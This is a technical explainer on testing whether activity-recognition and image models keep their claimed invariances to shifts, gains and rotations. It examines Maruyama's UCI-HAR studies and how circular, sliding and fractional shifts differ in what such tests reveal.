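# Test perturbations matched to a model's claimed invariances: how they are built and what they show about robustness

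## Invariance, group actions and changed test data

Human activity recognition is the task of identifying what a person is doing, such as walking or sitting, from the motion sensors in a phone or watch. A program takes a short stretch of sensor readings (a window) and outputs one activity from a fixed list. Maruyama (2025), in *Learning with Category-Equivariant Architectures for Human Activity Recognition*, names several things besides the activity that change the readings: a window can begin at any point in the wearer's stride, the phone can sit at any angle, and a sensor's gain, the positive factor that multiplies all its readings, can drift. Influences like these, which change the data but should not change the answer, are called nuisance factors.

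Some designers build models whose output stays the same when a nuisance factor changes. Evaluators often check such a model with a matched test, in which they make those same changes to the test data and measure how much accuracy the model keeps. A generic corruption benchmark instead uses a fixed set of distortions, such as noise and blur, chosen without regard to any one model's design. It is unclear how much a high score on a matched test shows about performance in real use, such as on a phone carried in a pocket, because the designer and the evaluator worked from the same list of changes.

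### Groups, actions and orbits

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three perpendicular axes of the phone, so each reading is a list of three numbers, say $(3, 4, 12)$. If we rotate the phone a quarter turn about its third axis, the same physical acceleration gives $(-4, 3, 12)$. The length of the reading, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2 + 12^2} = 13$, stays the same under any rotation.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) gives the standard definition of a group. A set of transformations is a group if applying any two members in succession is equivalent to applying a single member, one member (the identity) changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. A further condition, associativity, holds automatically for transformations. All rotations in three-dimensional space form the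 group SO(3). Positive gains also form a group: doubling and then tripling is the same as multiplying by 6, and halving undoes doubling. Circular time shifts form another group. They move every reading in a window by the same number of steps and return readings that fall off the end to the beginning.

A group's action specifies what each member $g$ does to an input $x$, and $gx$ stands for the result. The orbit of $x$ is the set of all such results. Under SO(3), the orbit of $(3, 4, 12)$ is the whole sphere of radius 13 centered at the origin. Under positive gains, it is the ray from the origin through $(3, 4, 12)$, excluding the origin. Under circular shifts, the orbit of a window of 128 readings has at most 128 members.

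A function $f$ is invariant if

$$f(gx) = f(x)$$

for every $g$ in the group and every input $x$, which is the same as saying that $f$ is constant on each orbit. It is equivariant if

$$f(gx) = g f(x),$$

so that the output changes in a known, corresponding way. Length is invariant to rotation. The average of all the readings in a window is equivariant to rotation, because rotating the readings and then averaging gives the same three numbers as averaging first and rotating afterwards. The function that returns only the first coordinate is neither: it goes from 3 to −4 in the example, and nobody could have worked out the −4 from the 3 alone.

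The $g$ on the right of the second equation may act differently from the $g$ on the left, since outputs and inputs can be different kinds of object. A gain of 2 turns $(3, 4, 12)$ into $(6, 8, 24)$ and doubles its length from 13 to 26. So length is invariant to rotation but only equivariant to gain. Crabbé and van der Schaar use a heartbeat recording to show when each property is appropriate. A model that labels the heartbeat as abnormal should give the same label after a time shift, but a map of the parts of the recording that mattered for that label should shift with the recording.

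Invariance discards information, and combining invariances discards more. Rotations and gains together can turn $(3, 4, 12)$ into any nonzero reading. All nonzero readings therefore lie in one orbit, and a function with both invariances gives them all the same output. A whole window retains more information because the same rotation and gain apply to all 128 readings, which preserves the pattern over time. Invariance alone doesn't establish whether the discarded information was needed to determine the correct answer. A perturbation is label-preserving only if it leaves that answer unchanged.

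### Three ways to get an invariance

*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi, 2024) splits a classifier into two parts. The first turns the input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the second turns the representation into a label. If the representation is invariant to a change in the input, the label is too, because the second part receives identical numbers. An invariant label does not imply an invariant representation, however, since the representation can change somewhat without changing the label.

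A model's architecture can make its representation invariant. Maruyama uses circular convolution followed by averaging over time, and a small example shows why this works. For the four-step window $(1, 0, 2, 5)$, subtracting each reading from the next one, wrapping round at the end, gives $(-1, 2, 3, -4)$. Replacing the negative numbers with zero and averaging gives 1.25. Shifting the window by one step gives $(5, 1, 0, 2)$, whose differences are $(-4, -1, 2, 3)$. These are the old differences shifted by one step, because the subtraction is equivariant. Replacing the negatives with zero and averaging again gives 1.25, because the average does not depend on the positions of the values.

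Another way to achieve invariance is to normalise the input before learning. Dividing a reading by its own length sends $(3, 4, 12)$ and $(6, 8, 24)$ to the same three numbers, so the gain cancels. A companion study, Maruyama's *Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition* (2025), does this for each sensor's whole window. It then replaces the three axes with the length at each instant, which removes rotation, and keeps only the strengths of the signal's frequencies, which a circular shift does not change. With either architecture or normalisation, the invariance is a mathematical property of the model, so it holds before training and for every input, up to rounding error.

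Augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the data, does not guarantee invariance. Speicher and colleagues reason that because the transformations are random and unrelated to the labels, a model has to become insensitive to them to reduce its training error. They used augmentation in their experiments because it works for any transformation that a programmer can write down, whereas building invariance into the architecture requires a new model design each time. Invariance learned through augmentation is a matter of degree, so it has to be measured. Their measure is the average distance between the representations of two images that differ only in the transformation, divided by the average distance between the representations of two randomly chosen images. Zero means perfect invariance, and a value near 1 means that the transformation moves the representation about as far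 as swapping in an unrelated image would.

They also found that when they reused representations for a new task, whether a representation had the invariances the task required often mattered at least as much as the amount of training data or the choice of architecture. An unsuitable invariance could make the representation worse, and this warning applies to all three routes.

### Stress tests and three scores

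The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to hold out a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-out part. This accuracy predicts performance on future data only if those data come from the same distribution as the training data. A difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, identified a reason why ordinary test scores can be a poor guide to performance under distribution shift. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed then determine which model it returns. Their simplest example is an epidemic in which infections initially grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission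 rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so many pairs $(\beta, D)$ fit them equally well. Two pairs that fit the early data identically can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

With real data too, models with similar accuracy on one test set can differ widely on another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic variants, all with similar accuracy on a British test set. Accuracy varied far more on a "non-British" test set, and the rank correlation between accuracy on the two sets was only 0.135. The same could happen with activity classifiers. If everyone in a dataset wears the phone the same way up, a model that relies on coordinates and one that relies on lengths might score equally on the ordinary test, then differ badly when someone turns the phone round. Building in an invariance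 can rule out some of the unwanted models in advance.

Their remedy for evaluation is the stress test, which checks an explicit statement of how a model should behave by observing its outputs on specially designed inputs. Two of the kinds they describe are relevant here. A shifted evaluation replaces each test example $(x, y)$ with $(T(x), y)$, where $T$ is a transformation and $y$ is the original label, and measures average performance again. A contrastive evaluation groups several transformed versions of one input into a matched set and checks whether the model's outputs differ within the set.

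Three scores follow from this. For a test set of $N$ examples, with $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

- Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unperturbed test set, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$.
- Perturbed accuracy is accuracy after the perturbations, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(g_i x_i) = y_i]$, usually with a fresh random $g_i$ for each example.
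- Consistency is how often two transformed versions of one input get the same prediction, whether right or wrong: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(g_i x_i) = f(h_i x_i)]$. One of the two may be the original, since the identity belongs to the group.

A model's accuracy can stay the same after a perturbation even when its predictions change. Suppose a model is right on windows 1, 2 and 3 out of four, and after a perturbation it is right on windows 2, 3 and 4. Accuracy is 75% both times, but two of the four predictions have changed, so consistency between the original and perturbed windows is 50%. Conversely, a useless program that answers "laying" for every window has a consistency of 100%.

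A consistency score should in principle average over the whole group. Crabbé and van der Schaar define such a score for explanations of a model, and for groups with more than $10^{32}$ members they estimate it from a random sample. SO(3) is infinite, so evaluators also have to sample rotations.

### The UCI-HAR dataset

The running example uses a dataset usually called UCI-HAR, introduced in *A Public Domain Dataset for Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (Anguita, Ghio and colleagues, 2013). Thirty volunteers aged 19 to 48 wore a Samsung Galaxy S II at the waist while they walked, climbed and descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down in a laboratory. Each went through the sequence twice, first with the phone fixed to the left side of the belt and then wherever they preferred. The phone's placement therefore varies somewhat, but the data are far from covering every possible orientation.

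The phone recorded acceleration and angular velocity, each along three axes, 50 times a second. Anguita and colleagues filtered out noise and used a second filter to split acceleration into a slowly changing part, which they took to be gravity, and the rest, which they took to be body motion. They cut the signals into 2.56-second windows of 128 readings, each overlapping the next by half. They preferred a window long enough to hold a full walking cycle of two steps, even for slow walkers.

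The dataset's official page, *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2012), lists 10,299 windows and describes a split by person, in which a random 70% of the volunteers supply the training data and the other 30% supply the test data. The test set has 2,947 windows, which leaves 7,352 for training. The original release contains only the overlapping windows, and Burzer, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *HARENA* that joining them end to end repeats half of the measurements. A later version of the dataset includes the full raw signals.

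The classes are fairly similar in size. The totals below come from *A distillation-based approach integrating continual learning and federated learning for pervasive services* (2021), and the test counts come from Anguita and colleagues' published results.

| Activity | All windows | Test windows |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1,722 | 496 |
| Walking upstairs | 1,544 | 471 |
| Walking downstairs | 1,406 | 420 |
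| Sitting | 1,777 | 491 |
| Standing | 1,906 | 532 |
| Laying | 1,944 | 537 |

Picking one of the six activities at random would be right 16.7% of the time. Always answering "laying", the largest class, would be right on 537 of the 2,947 test windows, or 18.2%. If a model's accuracy on perturbed data falls to about this level, it has lost essentially all of its ability to tell the activities apart.

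Splitting by person matters because people move differently. Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, trained the same network with and without this split. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.935 when no person was in both training and test data, and 0.967 when windows were split at random regardless of person. (Macro-F1 combines, for each class, the share of its windows that the model finds and the share of its predictions that are right, then averages over the classes.) Burzer and colleagues found a much larger gap across 29 activity datasets, with a median drop of 15.0 points on people absent from the training data, about three times the typical spread between architectures. So even the clean test on UCI-HAR contains one real distribution shift, a change of wearer.

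Ordinary clean accuracy on the official split depends on what goes into the model. Anguita and colleagues reached 96% with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and 561 features that they had designed by hand. In Pebrianto's comparison, eight untuned models scored between 0.899 and 0.926 in macro-F1 on the same split. Jarrar, Cresson and Paroissin (2026), in *Signature-Based Feature Learning for Human Activity Recognition*, got lower figures: an accuracy of 81.6% for their best model on raw signals and 85.8% for their best model overall. (Macro-F1 and accuracy are nearly interchangeable here; that last model scored 0.859 on the former.)

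Gravity is the most likely reason for the difference. Jarrar and colleagues used only body acceleration and angular velocity, while the other two studies also used acceleration that included gravity. Gravity reveals the phone's orientation, which changes when someone wearing the phone at the waist lies down. The 2013 classifier recognised all 537 laying windows, whereas the best model without gravity recognised 80.6% of them. The studies also differ in their features and classifiers, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of gravity. Still, a clean score on UCI-HAR is hard to interpret without knowing which acceleration signal the model received.

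## How a matched test is built: two studies of activity recognition

An evaluator can build a matched test in five steps:

1. State the claimed invariance precisely, naming both the changes and the output.
2. Write those changes as a group acting on the input, so that every perturbation is some member $g$ applied to a window $x$.
3. Choose a range and a distribution over the group, and draw a random $g$ for each test window.
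4. Replace each test window $x$ with $gx$, keep its label, and leave the training data alone.
5. Score several models that differ, as far as possible, only in which of the invariances they have.

Maruyama published two studies in November 2025 that follow this procedure on UCI-HAR. One compares sets of hand-designed features and the other compares neural networks. Both apply three changes at once to every test window: a circular shift of up to 18 readings in either direction (0.36 seconds), a separate gain between 0.7 and 1.4 for each sensor, and a random rotation. If $x_s(t)$ is the three-number reading of sensor $s$ at time $t$, the perturbed reading is

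$$(gx)_s(t) = \lambda_s R\,x_s(t-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the shift, $\lambda_s$ is the sensor's gain and $R$ is the rotation. The time $t-\Delta$ wraps round at the ends of the window. With a gain of 1.2 and a quarter turn about the third axis, the reading $(3, 4, 12)$ becomes $(-4.8, 3.6, 14.4)$ and moves to a new place in the window.

The shift only moves readings in time, the rotation only mixes the axes, and the gain multiplies all of a sensor's readings. An evaluator can therefore apply the three changes in any order and undo them in any order, so together they form one group. (In the network study, the protocol uses one rotation for both sensors, although the introduction describes an independent rotation for each.)

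### Choosing the range and the training data

Claims of invariance usually cover a whole group of transformations, but a test samples only part of it. The gains from 0.7 to 1.4 are not a group, since applying 1.4 twice gives 1.96, which is outside the range. Shifts of up to 18 readings are not a group either, since two of them can add up to more than 18. Of the transformations in these two studies, only the rotations range over their whole group.

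An exactly invariant model gets the same score whatever range of shifts and gains the evaluator chooses, because its output is constant on each orbit. The range changes only the other models' scores, so it determines how large the invariant model's advantage looks. A test with shifts of one reading and gains between 0.99 and 1.01 would also be matched, but it would barely separate the models.

One precaution is to test a perturbation at several strengths. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, did this for point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in three-dimensional space. They rotated test objects by 20, 40, 60, 80 and 120 degrees about each of three axes, using ten architectures and five datasets. The angle made a detectable difference in 105 of the 150 combinations of architecture, dataset and axis. The other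 45 were all the combinations involving three of the architectures, each with rotation invariance or equivariance built in.

Maruyama also varied the strength of the perturbations in the network study but gave no numbers, saying only that the invariant network degrades "sublinearly" and the others "superlinearly". A reader therefore cannot tell at what strength the networks start to diverge.

*Heat Field Signatures* (2026) carries out step 4 by training each method once, then testing it on the original point clouds and again on the same clouds, each with its own random rotation. Nothing else changes, so the difference between the two scores is the effect of rotation. A difference of zero could still be a coincidence of the dataset, so the paper also compares the features before and after rotation. For the paper's own method, the features differed by between $10^{-7}$ and $4 \times 10^{-6}$,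 which is the size of rounding error.

"Leave the training data alone" needs a qualification, because many training recipes already include some augmentation. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) describes three standard settings for point clouds:

| Rotations in training | Rotations in testing | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| About the vertical axis | About the vertical axis | Performance on familiar rotations |
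| About the vertical axis | Any | Generalisation to unfamiliar rotations |
| Any | Any | Performance after training on every kind of rotation |

A model without built-in invariance can do badly in the middle setting and well in the last one. This matters for Maruyama's studies because the feature study used no augmentation, while the network study mentions augmentation that matched the test.

### Four sets of features

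Every model in the feature study uses the same type of linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each activity and picks the activity with the largest sum. The models are all trained the same way, on unperturbed windows, and differ only in their input features.

| Features | Built-in invariance | Accuracy on perturbed windows |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | None | 0.188 |
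| Time and gain | Circular shifts and gains | 0.444 |
| Orientation pooling | Rotations | 0.598 |
| All | Shifts, gains and rotations | 0.645 |

The raw set has 768 numbers per window, one for each of the 128 readings on six axes. A linear classifier gives each number a fixed weight. After a shift of 10 readings and a quarter turn about the third axis, the position for the accelerometer's first axis at reading 40 holds the negative of what the second axis measured at reading 30. The weight for that position now multiplies a number from a different moment and direction, and a linear classifier cannot correct for this.

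Orientation pooling replaces the three axes with their length. The time-and-gain set omits this step and relies on the normalisation and the frequency strengths. The full set combines orientation pooling with both of these, and adds the average of the two sensors' frequency strengths and one overall amplitude per sensor. It has only 74 numbers, which would fit 24 frequency strengths for each sensor, 24 for the average, and two amplitudes. The amplitudes change with gain, so even the full set is not entirely gain-invariant. Keeping 16 or 32 frequencies gave similar trends.

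The improvement from each invariance depends on which is added first. Time and gain invariance adds 0.256 to the score of the raw features but only 0.047 to the score of features that already have orientation pooling. Orientation pooling adds 0.410 if it comes first and 0.201 if it comes second. If the two contributions were independent, the full set would score $0.188 + 0.256 + 0.410 = 0.854$, but it scores 0.645.

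The test also applies all three perturbations together, so one cannot tell which of them lowered the scores. The raw classifier might fail under rotation alone, or only under all three together. Three more test sets, each with a single perturbation, would settle this and add 12 scores. The study's conclusion recommends standard test suites that isolate the components, because they would be more informative than one aggregate accuracy.

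### Three neural networks

The network study replaces hand-designed features with learned ones. Two of its three networks are nearly identical, each with two convolutional layers with filters nine readings wide, followed by an average over time and a linear classifier. They differ in how they treat the ends of the window, where a filter extends beyond the available readings. The plain network fills the missing places with zeros (zero padding), and the circular network fills them with readings from the other end (circular padding). As a result, only the circular network is exactly invariant to circular shifts.

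Maruyama calls the third network CatEquiv, after category theory, the branch of mathematics that the study uses to describe the group and the hierarchy of sensors and axes together. It processes a window as follows:

1. It divides each sensor's readings by their overall size, which cancels the gain, and sets aside the logarithm of that size.
2. It passes the same circular filters over each of the six axes.
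3. For each sensor, it replaces the three filtered axes with their length at each instant.
4. It applies more circular filters at three time scales, again the same for both sensors.
5. It averages the two sensors, smooths the result and averages over time.
6. It gives the outcome, along with the two logarithms from step 1, to a linear classifier.

The network is exactly invariant to shifts and rotations but not to gain, because a gain of $\lambda$ adds $\log \lambda$ to one of the classifier's inputs. Maruyama includes the logarithms to give the classifier some information about how vigorous the movement was. The matched test therefore covers slightly more than the network's exact invariances.

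The length in step 3 is invariant to rotation only because the axes share their filters in step 2. Suppose a filter doubled the first axis and left the other two unchanged. The reading $(3, 4, 12)$ would become $(6, 4, 12)$, with a length of 14. After a quarter turn the reading is $(-4, 3, 12)$, which would become $(-8, 3, 12)$, with a length of about 14.7. If the filter doubled all three axes, the length would be 26 both before and after the turn.

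On the perturbed test set the three networks scored:

| Network | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, zero padding | 0.175 | 0.116 |
| Circular padding | 0.440 | 0.420 |
| CatEquiv | 0.726 | 0.731 |

Most of CatEquiv's remaining errors involve sitting, standing and laying.

CatEquiv differs from the circular network in many ways, some of which, such as the three time scales, have nothing to do with invariance. Maruyama therefore ran an ablation, which removes one component at a time from the full network and measures the change in macro-F1. The last column below subtracts each change from 0.731.

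| Change to CatEquiv | Change in macro-F1 | Resulting macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the length across axes | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| Use separate filters for each axis | −0.18 | 0.55 |
| Replace circular padding with zero padding | −0.10 | 0.63 |
| Remove the gain normalisation and the logarithms | −0.05 | 0.68 |
| Use a single time scale | −0.04 | 0.69 |
| Remove a rescaling step between the two stages | −0.02 | 0.71 |
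| Remove the smoothing | −0.02 | 0.71 |

The two changes that break rotation invariance produce the largest losses. This is decent evidence that the invariance contributes to the score on this test, since each variant leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The components without a direct role in invariance contribute little.

Maruyama also lists consistency across the sensor hierarchy among the largest contributors. The paper gives no evidence for the part that concerns the two sensors, because no row of the ablation tests the shared filters in step 4 or the averaging in step 5.

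### The baselines

The classifier on raw features and the plain network both end up doing about as well as guessing. Of the 2,947 windows, the raw-feature classifier gets 18.8% right, about 17 more windows than always answering "laying" would, and the plain network gets 17.5% right, about 21 fewer. The plain network's macro-F1 is 0.116, below the roughly 0.17 expected from picking activities at random.

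A baseline at this level shows that a model can fail completely under the combined perturbation. It is much less useful for measuring improvement. The full feature set scores 46 points higher than the raw one, but the raw classifier's score could hardly have fallen further, so a milder perturbation might have brought it just as low.

Neither study's results section gives any model's accuracy on unperturbed data. This is a small omission for a representation with exact invariance, since the feature study proves that its expected error is the same on perturbed and unperturbed data. It is a serious omission for the baselines, because a fall from 90% to 18% would mean that the perturbation ruined a good classifier, while a fall from 50% to 18% would mean that the classifier was poor to begin with. Other researchers' scores on unperturbed UCI-HAR data can't show how accurate these baselines were,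 because they come from different models.

Scores on unperturbed data can also show that invariance has lowered performance. Chowdhury and colleagues compared two standard point-cloud networks, PointNet and DGCNN, with equivariant versions of both. The equivariant versions' internal representations stayed essentially fixed as the objects turned. But on unrotated objects from ten categories, PointNet scored 0.899 and its equivariant version 0.877, while DGCNN scored 0.934 and its equivariant version 0.874. Scores on rotated objects alone would not show the 6-point gap between the two DGCNN versions. It is unknown whether CatEquiv loses a comparable amount on unperturbed windows.

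How the baselines are trained matters even more. The classifiers in the feature study are never trained on perturbed windows, so the study compares built-in invariance with no attempt at invariance. This is a fair test of what the features guarantee by themselves, but it does not show that a designer needs them, since augmentation might have achieved the same result.

Baek, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation-Invariant Multi-IMU Activity Recognition under Independent Per-Location Orientation Shifts*, ran the missing comparison on other activity datasets. Volunteers in these datasets wore sensors at several places on the body, and the test gave each place its own fixed random rotation. One of the baselines was MC-CNN, a convolutional network with no rotation invariance. Its macro-F1, in percent, was as follows on three of the datasets:

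| Dataset | Clean test | Rotated test | Rotated test, after training on rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 80.5 | 31.5 | 79.1 |
| DSADS | 82.8 | 30.6 | 81.8 |
| Opportunity | 41.2 | 11.8 | 33.6 |

On PAMAP2, rotation lowered the ordinary network's score by 49 points, and augmentation recovered nearly 48 of them. On DSADS, augmentation recovered 51 of 52. On the same rotated test data, an invariant network would therefore look far better than the ordinary network but only slightly better than the augmented one. Architecture can still improve on augmentation. On Opportunity, augmentation recovered only about three-quarters of the loss, and Baek and colleagues found that their rotation-invariant network outperformed the augmented baselines. However, they omit the augmented networks' clean scores, so their table doesn't show whether augmentation lowers scores on unrotated data.

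In the network study, it is less clear which networks were trained on perturbed data. Maruyama writes that the comparison used "matched train-time augmentation", and the caption of a table of CatEquiv's scores by activity also mentions augmented training. But the description of the training procedure doesn't give the ranges of the augmentation or confirm that all three networks received it. If the plain network did train on shifted, rescaled and rotated windows, it scored at the level of guessing on perturbations it had been trained on, in sharp contrast to MC-CNN. If it did not, the comparison mixes a difference in architecture with a difference in training. The two studies use different datasets and networks, so the contrast with MC-CNN doesn't show that anything went wrong, but it is a reason to find out how the plain network was trained.

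It is also unclear whether the circular network received gain-normalised readings. The study describes gain normalisation as part of preparing the dataset, which suggests that all three networks did, but elsewhere it describes the circular network as having only time-shift equivariance. Depending on which description is accurate, the circular network already has either most of CatEquiv's protection against gain changes or none of it.

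The effect of padding is also puzzling. The plain and circular networks differ only in their padding, and their macro-F1 differs by 0.30. Maruyama attributes this difference to time-shift equivariance. But in the ablation, replacing circular padding with zero padding in CatEquiv lowers macro-F1 by 0.10, to about 0.63. That is still more than five times the score of the plain network, which also uses zero padding.

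Padding directly affects only a small part of each window. A filter nine readings wide extends at most four places past the end, so after two layers padding can alter eight positions at each end, or 16 out of 128. With the same learned weights, the plain and circular networks compute identical values at the other 112 positions before averaging. Their weights may differ, though, because each network trains separately. The feature study shows that an invariance can matter more to one model than to another, so 0.30 and 0.10 do not contradict each other. But neither figure measures the value of time-shift equivariance for models in general, and the published results do not explain the difference between them.

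Chowdhury and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They trained each of their ten architectures with and without a penalty for changing its representation under perturbation, and kept the training budget, schedule and rule for selecting the final model the same. Training with the penalty also exposes a network to perturbed data, so they added a control that received the perturbed data without the penalty. The control showed that most of the benefit came from the perturbed data. They released their code and trained models, and Baek and colleagues also released code.

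Maruyama's network study does not link to any code. The missing clean scores for activity recognition would be quick to obtain, since all three networks train in minutes on a single graphics card. A later paper, *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (Maruyama, 2025), develops the general theory and proves that networks of this kind can approximate any continuous equivariant function. *Categorical Trace Loop Networks for Gauge-Randomized Holonomy Regression* (Maruyama, 2026) applies the approach to a synthetic problem in which rotations link the points of a grid and each point has its own arbitrary coordinate system. A network restricted to quantities that do not depend on those coordinates had an average error of 0.17, compared with about 0.81 for two alternatives.

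## Time shifts: circular, sliding and fractional

Maruyama's tests use a circular shift to represent a common occurrence in real use, a window that begins at a different point in the wearer's stride. The circular shift differs from this real change at the ends of the window. Suppose a window holds the readings $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and the sensor's next reading is 0. A window that starts one reading later holds $(2, 3, 4, 0)$. This is a sliding shift. A circular shift moves the 1 to the end instead of taking in the new reading, which gives $(2, 3, 4, 1)$.

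### Why a circular shift leaves some outputs unchanged

A circular shift by $t$ steps turns a window $x$ of $T$ readings into

$$(\tau_t x)(n) = x\big((n+t) \bmod T\big),$$

where "mod $T$" means that the count returns to 0 after $T-1$. The Fourier transform describes the same window as a sum of waves. Its coefficient for the wave that completes $r$ cycles per window is

$$\hat{x}[r] = \sum_{n=0}^{T-1} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i r n/T}.$$

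Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the position of the wave's peaks. The shifted window contains the same $T$ readings in the same cyclic order, so renumbering the terms of the sum yields

$$\widehat{\tau_t x}[r] = e^{2\pi i r t/T}\,\hat{x}[r].$$

The extra factor has magnitude 1, so it changes the angle but not the strength, which is why Maruyama's feature study keeps only the magnitudes. An earlier paper, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), gives a classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum (the squares of these magnitudes) as an example of full translation invariance.

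The shift doesn't change the result of circular convolution followed by averaging, because the convolution's output shifts along with its input and the average doesn't depend on order. The last column below gives results for the small network from the earlier example, which takes the differences between neighbouring readings, replaces negative ones with zero and averages.

| Window | Constant term | One cycle | Two cycles | Small network |
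|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ | 10 | 2.83 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Circular shift, $(2, 3, 4, 1)$ | 10 | 2.83 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Sliding shift, $(2, 3, 4, 0)$ | 9 | 3.61 | 3 | 1 |

The one-cycle column can be checked by multiplying the four readings by $1$, $-i$, $-1$ and $i$ and adding the results. The original gives $-2+2i$ and the circular shift gives $-2-2i$, both with magnitude $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$. The sliding shift gives $-2-3i$, with magnitude $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.61$. So both kinds of model are exactly invariant to the circular shift but not to the sliding one.

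### How much a sliding shift changes

The sliding window $s$ and the circularly shifted window $c$ agree everywhere except in the last $t$ places. There, $s$ has the new readings $x(T), x(T+1), \ldots$ and $c$ has the old readings $x(0), x(1), \ldots$. Changing one reading by some amount changes every Fourier coefficient by a complex number of that magnitude, so

$$\Big|\,|\hat{s}[r]| - |\hat{c}[r]|\,\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} \big|x(T+j) - x(j)\big|.$$

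In the example, the right-hand side is $|0 - 1| = 1$, and the two magnitudes change by 0.78 and 1. The loss of exact invariance may therefore be small or large, depending on how much the entering readings differ from the ones they replace. Maruyama's shifts move about 9 of the 128 readings on average, and 18 at most.

In a convolutional network, the new readings have a more local effect. Maruyama's circular network has two layers of filters nine readings wide, so each position after the second layer depends on the 17 readings centred on it. If 18 readings change, they affect $18 + 16 = 34$ of the 128 positions. The other 94 stay the same, unless the network also normalises each window by its overall size.

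Another problem with the circular test affects the baselines. The shifted window $(2, 3, 4, 1)$ contains a sudden drop from 4 to 1 that the sensor never recorded. A network with circular padding already treats the 4 and the 1 as neighbours in the original window, so it processes this artificial jump in both training and testing, whereas a network with zero padding, trained on unshifted windows, processes it only in testing. Some of the zero-padded network's loss of accuracy may therefore come from a jump that would not occur on a real phone.

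A signal can be shifted without introducing such a jump. *Learning by Shifting* (Shamba, Bach and Taylor, 2026) trains networks without labels by rewarding similar representations for two overlapping stretches of the same sequence, each two-thirds of its length. Both stretches contain only consecutive readings from the real signal.

### Image classifiers under circular and ordinary shifts

Image researchers adopted circular shifts to rule out effects from the image's edges. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), the experiments on small images combine them with circular convolution so that any loss of equivariance comes from the network. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) makes the same choice to separate edge effects from those of downsampling, the step in which a network keeps only some of its values to save computation.

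Downsampling usually keeps every second value from a fixed starting point. From $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ it keeps $(1, 3)$, but from the circularly shifted $(2, 3, 4, 1)$ it keeps $(2, 4)$, so a shift of one step replaces all the values that later layers receive. Chaman and Dokmanić's remedy, adaptive polyphase sampling, compares the two possible halves and keeps the one with the larger sum of squares. The original's halves are $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 4)$, with sums 10 and 20, and the shifted version's are $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 1)$, with sums 20 and 10, so the method keeps $(2, 4)$ both times.

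New content can change which half the method selects. If the next value is 0, the sliding window $(2, 3, 4, 0)$ still yields $(2, 4)$. If the next value is 9, the halves of $(2, 3, 4, 9)$ are $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 9)$, and the method switches to $(3, 9)$. *Investigating Shift Equivalence of Convolutional Neural Networks in Industrial Defect Segmentation* (2023) explains that the guarantee fails under ordinary shifts because one half gains an element that the original did not contain, which can change the selection.

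On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, adaptive sampling raised the consistency of ResNet-18, a standard network, from 90.88% to 100% under circular shifts. With adaptive sampling, the network was fully consistent even before training. Under ordinary shifts, with zeros filling the border, consistency rose from 90.81% to 95.12%. That removes about half of the disagreements but does not guarantee consistency.

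Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, extended the idea to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together. A fixed grid of patches causes the same trouble as fixed downsampling, so they made the grid's position depend on the image's content. For one of these transformers, Swin-T, consistency on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, changed as follows:

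| Dataset and shift | Original Swin-T | Redesigned Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, circular | 86.68% | 99.98% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 92.41% | 93.24% |
| CIFAR-10, circular | 83.30% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 86.35% | 96.00% |

On ImageNet, the redesign removed nearly all the disagreements under circular shifts but only about a ninth of them under ordinary shifts. On CIFAR-10, it removed about 70% even under ordinary shifts. The treatment of the border may explain part of this difference, though this is a guess because the datasets differ in many other ways. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues filled the border with zeros on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they shifted a larger photograph and then cropped it, which brings in real scenery. The ImageNet results show that a model can score almost perfectly under circular shifts and still improve very little under ordinary ones.

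### Shifts by a fraction of a sample

Camera movement rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. Likewise, when a phone takes a reading every 0.02 seconds, the readings aren't synchronized with the wearer's stride. If a stride begins 0.01 seconds later, the signal shifts by half the interval between readings.

*Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) defines a fractional shift by treating the samples as points on a continuous curve. Exactly one curve passes through all of them and contains no frequencies above half the sampling rate. The shift resamples this curve at points between the original samples.

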